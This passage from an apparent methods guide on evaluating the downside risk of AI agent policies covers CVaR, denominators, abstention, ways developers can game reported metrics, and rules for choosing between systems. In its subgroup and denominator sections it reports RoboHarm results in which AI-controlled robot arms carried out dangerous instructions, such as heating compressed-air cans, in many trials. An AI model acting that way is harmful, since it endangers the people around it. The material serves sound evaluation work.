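| Baseline | Existing indexes, timed on the same query | Same |
| Unit of action | One query offered to the policy | Same |
| Mean effect (95% interval) | +1.4 (+0.4 to +2.4) | +1.4 (+1.0 to +1.8) |
| Share slowed by more than 1 second (95% interval) | 5% (1.6% to 11.3%) | 10% (4.9% to 17.6%) |
| Average loss in those cases | 20 | 4 |
| CVaR at α = 5% and 10% | −20 and −10 | −4 and −4 |
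| Cases in each tail | 5 and 10 | 5 and 10 |
| Worst effect seen | −20 | −4 |
| Abstention rate | 15% | 0% |
| Treated as random | Choice of queries, one model call per query | Same |
| Read queries: mean, number slowed | +3.0, 0 of 80 | +1.4, 8 of 80 |
| Write queries: mean, number slowed | −5.0, 5 of 20 | +1.4, 2 of 20 |

The *baseline* should be what the operator would really do without the policy, because every other line depends on it. The *unit of action* defines what counts as one case. Here, queries that the policy leaves alone also count.

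The *mean* needs an interval because rare large losses make it unstable. A's interval is almost three times as wide as B's. If A's record had contained two losses instead of five, with gains of 3 in place of the other three, its mean would have been about +2.1, and with eight losses it would have been about +0.7.

The *share* needs an interval for the same reason. A's share is 5 points lower than B's, but with independent queries the margin of error on that difference is about 7 points, so we can't conclude from this test that A does harm less often. The *materiality threshold* of one second keeps timing noise out of the count. A developer could set it at the smallest delay a user would notice.

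The *average loss* when the effect is negative separates trivial failures from serious ones. In ShellBench's restaurant task, 522 of 531 attempts chose the right restaurant, but 331 attempts failed only because they didn't name the files they had relied on. Those 331 received the same grade as a recommendation for a restaurant that was closed that evening.

*CVaR* at two levels gives some idea of the tail's shape. A's CVaR halves when α doubles from 5% to 10% because all its losses lie in the worst 5%, while B's stays the same because its losses are spread evenly across the worst 10%. The *number of cases in the tail* shows that both 5% figures are averages of only five queries. A developer with thousands of cases should add a confidence limit.

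The *worst effect seen* gives people a particular case to investigate, but worse effects may be possible. After 100 independent cases, up to about 3% of effects could be worse than the worst one observed, which would be more than half of the 5% tail.

The *abstention rate* shows whether a policy rarely does harm only because it rarely acts. It also shows what the zeros in A's record mean.

The line on what the developer *treated as random* shows which sources of variation the figures include. Policies A and B had one model call per query, with the model version and prompt fixed, so the table doesn't show how the results would change after a model update. Xu and colleagues similarly point out that rerunning a trading agent on the same year of prices measures the variation in its answers but doesn't provide another year of market history.

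Results by *subgroup* can change the decision. A acted on only five write queries and slowed all of them. If the operator stopped A from acting on write queries, this record would have a mean of +2.4 and no losses. The operator would need to confirm this on new queries, because they chose the restriction after seeing the results.

An overall figure can hide a similar reversal in real tests. RoboHarm gave AI-controlled robot arms five dangerous instructions, 20 times each. According to Digital Trends' *Worrying tests show AI robots following dangerous instructions like stabbing*, Claude Fable 5.1 carried out the instruction in 34 of 100 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 60. But Claude heated a can of compressed air in 16 of 20 trials, compared with 12 of the 19 trials GPT-6 Astra did not refuse.

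If a test records only success or failure, the developer can leave out the CVaR lines because they would add no information beyond the failure rate. If the effects are not confidential, publishing all of them lets readers recalculate the table with their own threshold and tail level.

### Choosing the denominator

Suppose a system sees 1,000 opportunities to act, acts on 100 of them and does harm in 50. Harmful actions make up 5% of opportunities, but half of the system's actions are harmful. The two figures are related by

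harm per opportunity = action rate × harm per action.

An operator who wants to predict total harm needs the share of all cases in which the system takes a negative-effect action (5%), while a user deciding whether to accept a proposed action needs the share of actions that have negative effects (50%). Readers can calculate either figure from the other if the report also gives the action rate.

Ranking policies by the number of harmful approvals can give the opposite order from ranking them by the share of approvals that are harmful. In Rovai's simulation with a strong hidden factor, following the raw association in the log led to fewer harmful approvals than approving everything. But it approved so few useful actions that about 80% of its approvals were harmful, compared with 45.5% for approving everything.

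In RoboHarm, Claude Fable 5.1 carried out 34% of all the dangerous instructions, or 43% if the 20 it refused on safety grounds are excluded. MolmoAct2 had the lowest rate by either measure, carrying out six instructions and making no safety refusals. MolmoAct2 cannot refuse in language, so RoboHarm cautions against reading its failures to carry out instructions as safety decisions. Testing it on harmless tasks of similar difficulty would help show whether it was safe or just incapable.

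Excluding runs in which an agent produced nothing can also change a comparison. In ShellBench, the share of runs that failed a safety criterion was 11.1 percentage points higher for Gemini 4 Carbon than for GPT-6 Astra. Among runs that left files, the gap was 6.8 points. Part of the original gap may come from runs that failed by omitting something the task required.

For an agent that decides when to help, the evaluator also has to define what counts as an opportunity to help. Tang and colleagues recommend fixing the full stream of opportunities before the test, including moments when the user needs nothing. A benchmark in which every case contains a problem can't test whether an agent stays silent when it should. But if users need help at only 2% of moments, an agent that never speaks is right 98% of the time, so accuracy is a poor score here.

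The percentage of opportunities with a false alert also depends on how long each opportunity lasts. One false alert an hour is 1.7% of opportunities if each opportunity lasts a minute and 0.03% if each lasts a second. Tang and colleagues therefore also report false interventions per hour, a rate that does not depend on how the evaluator divides the time.

### How the numbers can be gamed

Policy B's record can look much safer even if its choices of index don't improve. Each row of the table makes one change to the original record.

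| Change | Mean effect | Share of negative effects | CVaR at α = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.4 | 10% | −4 |
| Leave a random 80% of queries alone | +0.28 | 2% | −1.6 |
| Count each action as five steps | +0.28 | 2% | −1.6 |
| Count ten queries as one action | +14 | 0% | +14 |
| Use a baseline 5 seconds slower | +6.4 | 0% | +1 |

A system that abstains at random reduces harm and benefit in the same proportion. The lower mean shows the lost benefit if the developer averages over all opportunities, including those where the system abstained. A developer could hide this loss by reporting the mean per action but harmful actions as a share of all opportunities, so both figures should use the same denominator.

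Abstaining can be a skill if the system identifies the cases it would handle badly. Tang and colleagues propose a *coverage–risk curve* to test this. The evaluator ranks opportunities by the system's confidence, then plots the average loss among the actions the system would take as the confidence threshold falls. Random abstention gives a flat curve, because the remaining actions are as risky as before. The evaluator can also use the curve to compare two systems with different abstention rates at the same coverage.

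Splitting each action into five steps gives the same figures as abstaining on 80% of queries, because both add four zeros for every real effect, but splitting leaves the total harm unchanged. Counting ten queries as one action also hides losses, because the row assumes one loss in each group of ten, and the nine gains more than cover it. Using a unit that the system can't change, such as one user request, and adding together all its effects prevents both problems. Tang and colleagues similarly let repeated alerts about the same event count as only one success.

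A weak baseline can make losses look like gains. Developers can guard against this by reporting effects against both current practice and a simple alternative, such as doing nothing. In trading, Xue uses a buy-and-hold baseline to test whether an agent adds anything to simply owning the assets. Leaving out costs also makes results look better. Xu and colleagues cite a reproduction of one trading system in which the Sharpe ratio, the average return relative to its variability, was 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after.

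A developer who chooses α after the test can pick the most flattering comparison. Policy C from the earlier example has an effect of −20 in 1% of cases and 0 in the rest. It ties with B at α = 5%, but B has the better CVaR at 1% (−4 against −20) and C has the better one at 10% (−2 against −4), so the developer of either policy could truthfully claim the better CVaR. A dated plan that fixes the baseline, unit, threshold and both tail levels before the test prevents this.

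The plan also has to cover how the system is chosen. Xu and colleagues found that the developers of FinMem, a trading agent, chose the risk setting that gave the highest return in the test period. The developers repeated their trials and ran a significance test, but neither corrects for that choice. Xu and colleagues explain that four prompts and three memory settings give 12 configurations, and five runs of each give 60 results to choose from.

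The same selection distorts downside measures. Suppose all 12 configurations do harm in 5% of cases, and the developer tests each on a separate set of 200 independent cases. The configuration with the fewest harmful actions will show harm in about 2.7% of its test cases on average. If the developer instead picks the best of 60 such runs, the figure falls to about 1.8%. Choosing the configuration on one set of cases and reporting its results on another removes this bias.

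Training can exploit measurement errors even if nobody intends to cheat. In *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) discuss learned simulators that predict the results of a robot's actions. They cite an established finding that optimisation leads to situations in which such a simulator is too optimistic, so improving its average accuracy may not prevent catastrophic failures. A developer who trains a policy to improve its simulated CVaR therefore needs to calculate the final reported CVaR from real outcomes, or at least from a separate simulator.

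### Deciding with several numbers

Once the figures are reliable, someone has to choose a system. One option is to plot each candidate's mean against its CVaR and discard any candidate that another matches or beats on both. Those that remain form a *mean–CVaR curve*. Among the seven kinds of scheduling program in the comparison by Karimi and colleagues, three remain:

| Program | Mean effect | CVaR at α = 5% |
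|---|---|---|
| Trained on the mean, with hard streams added | +39.0% | −12.2% |
| Trained with altered request values (RAISE) | +35.5% | −8.6% |
| Trained on CVaR | +12.3% | +6.0% |

The curve suits a developer who sells to customers with different attitudes to risk, or a committee that wants to see how much average performance it would give up for extra safety. People still have to make the final choice, so the curve can't serve as an automatic rule. A program can also end up on the curve because of sampling error, as may have happened with RAISE.

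Another option is to set a limit on the downside and choose the highest mean within it. With a CVaR limit of −10%, this rule selects RAISE, and with a limit of zero, it selects the program trained on CVaR. A limit suits harms that gains cannot offset, such as a breach of the law or a loss that would close the business. However, a small change in the limit can have a large effect. Moving it from −9% to −8% lowers the best available mean from +35.5% to +12.3%, so the operator should know the reason for the chosen limit.

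Setting a limit also requires deciding who has the burden of proof when the measurement is uncertain. Suppose an operator allows at most 10% of queries to become slower by more than a second. Policy A's measured share is 5%, but its interval extends to 11.3%. The policy passes if the operator uses the estimate and fails if the developer has to show that the true share is below the limit. For serious harms, the burden of proof should fall on the developer, because otherwise a small test makes it easier to pass.

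The third option is a weighted sum of the mean and CVaR. The program trained with hard streams scores highest when the weight on CVaR is below about 49%, RAISE scores highest between 49% and about 61%, and the program trained on CVaR scores highest above that. A weighted sum suits repeated automatic choices, such as those in a training run, when the same party receives the gains and bears the losses. The weights, like α, must be fixed in advance, because here a developer could make any of the three programs score highest by choosing the weights afterwards.

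Weighted sums are unsuitable for enforcing permissions. Suppose a score subtracts 1,000 points for deleting a customer's data without consent. An agent that maximises the average score would accept a 0.19% chance of deleting the data to gain 2 points. Tang and colleagues therefore treat authorisation as a strict condition that no benefit can override. They also exclude any action whose probability of a severe loss exceeds a set limit. Their model chooses among the remaining actions by a weighted sum of benefits and drawbacks, with further limits on drawbacks such as interruptions.

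This combination of limits and weights suits many AI agents, because most of their mistakes are small and a few are irreversible. Checking the limits still takes a lot of data. Suppose customers leave after a delay of ten seconds, and the operator allows such delays on at most 1% of queries. Policy A clearly fails, with five such delays in 100 queries. Policy B has none in 100, but by the 3/*n* rule it would need about 300 queries without such a delay to pass.
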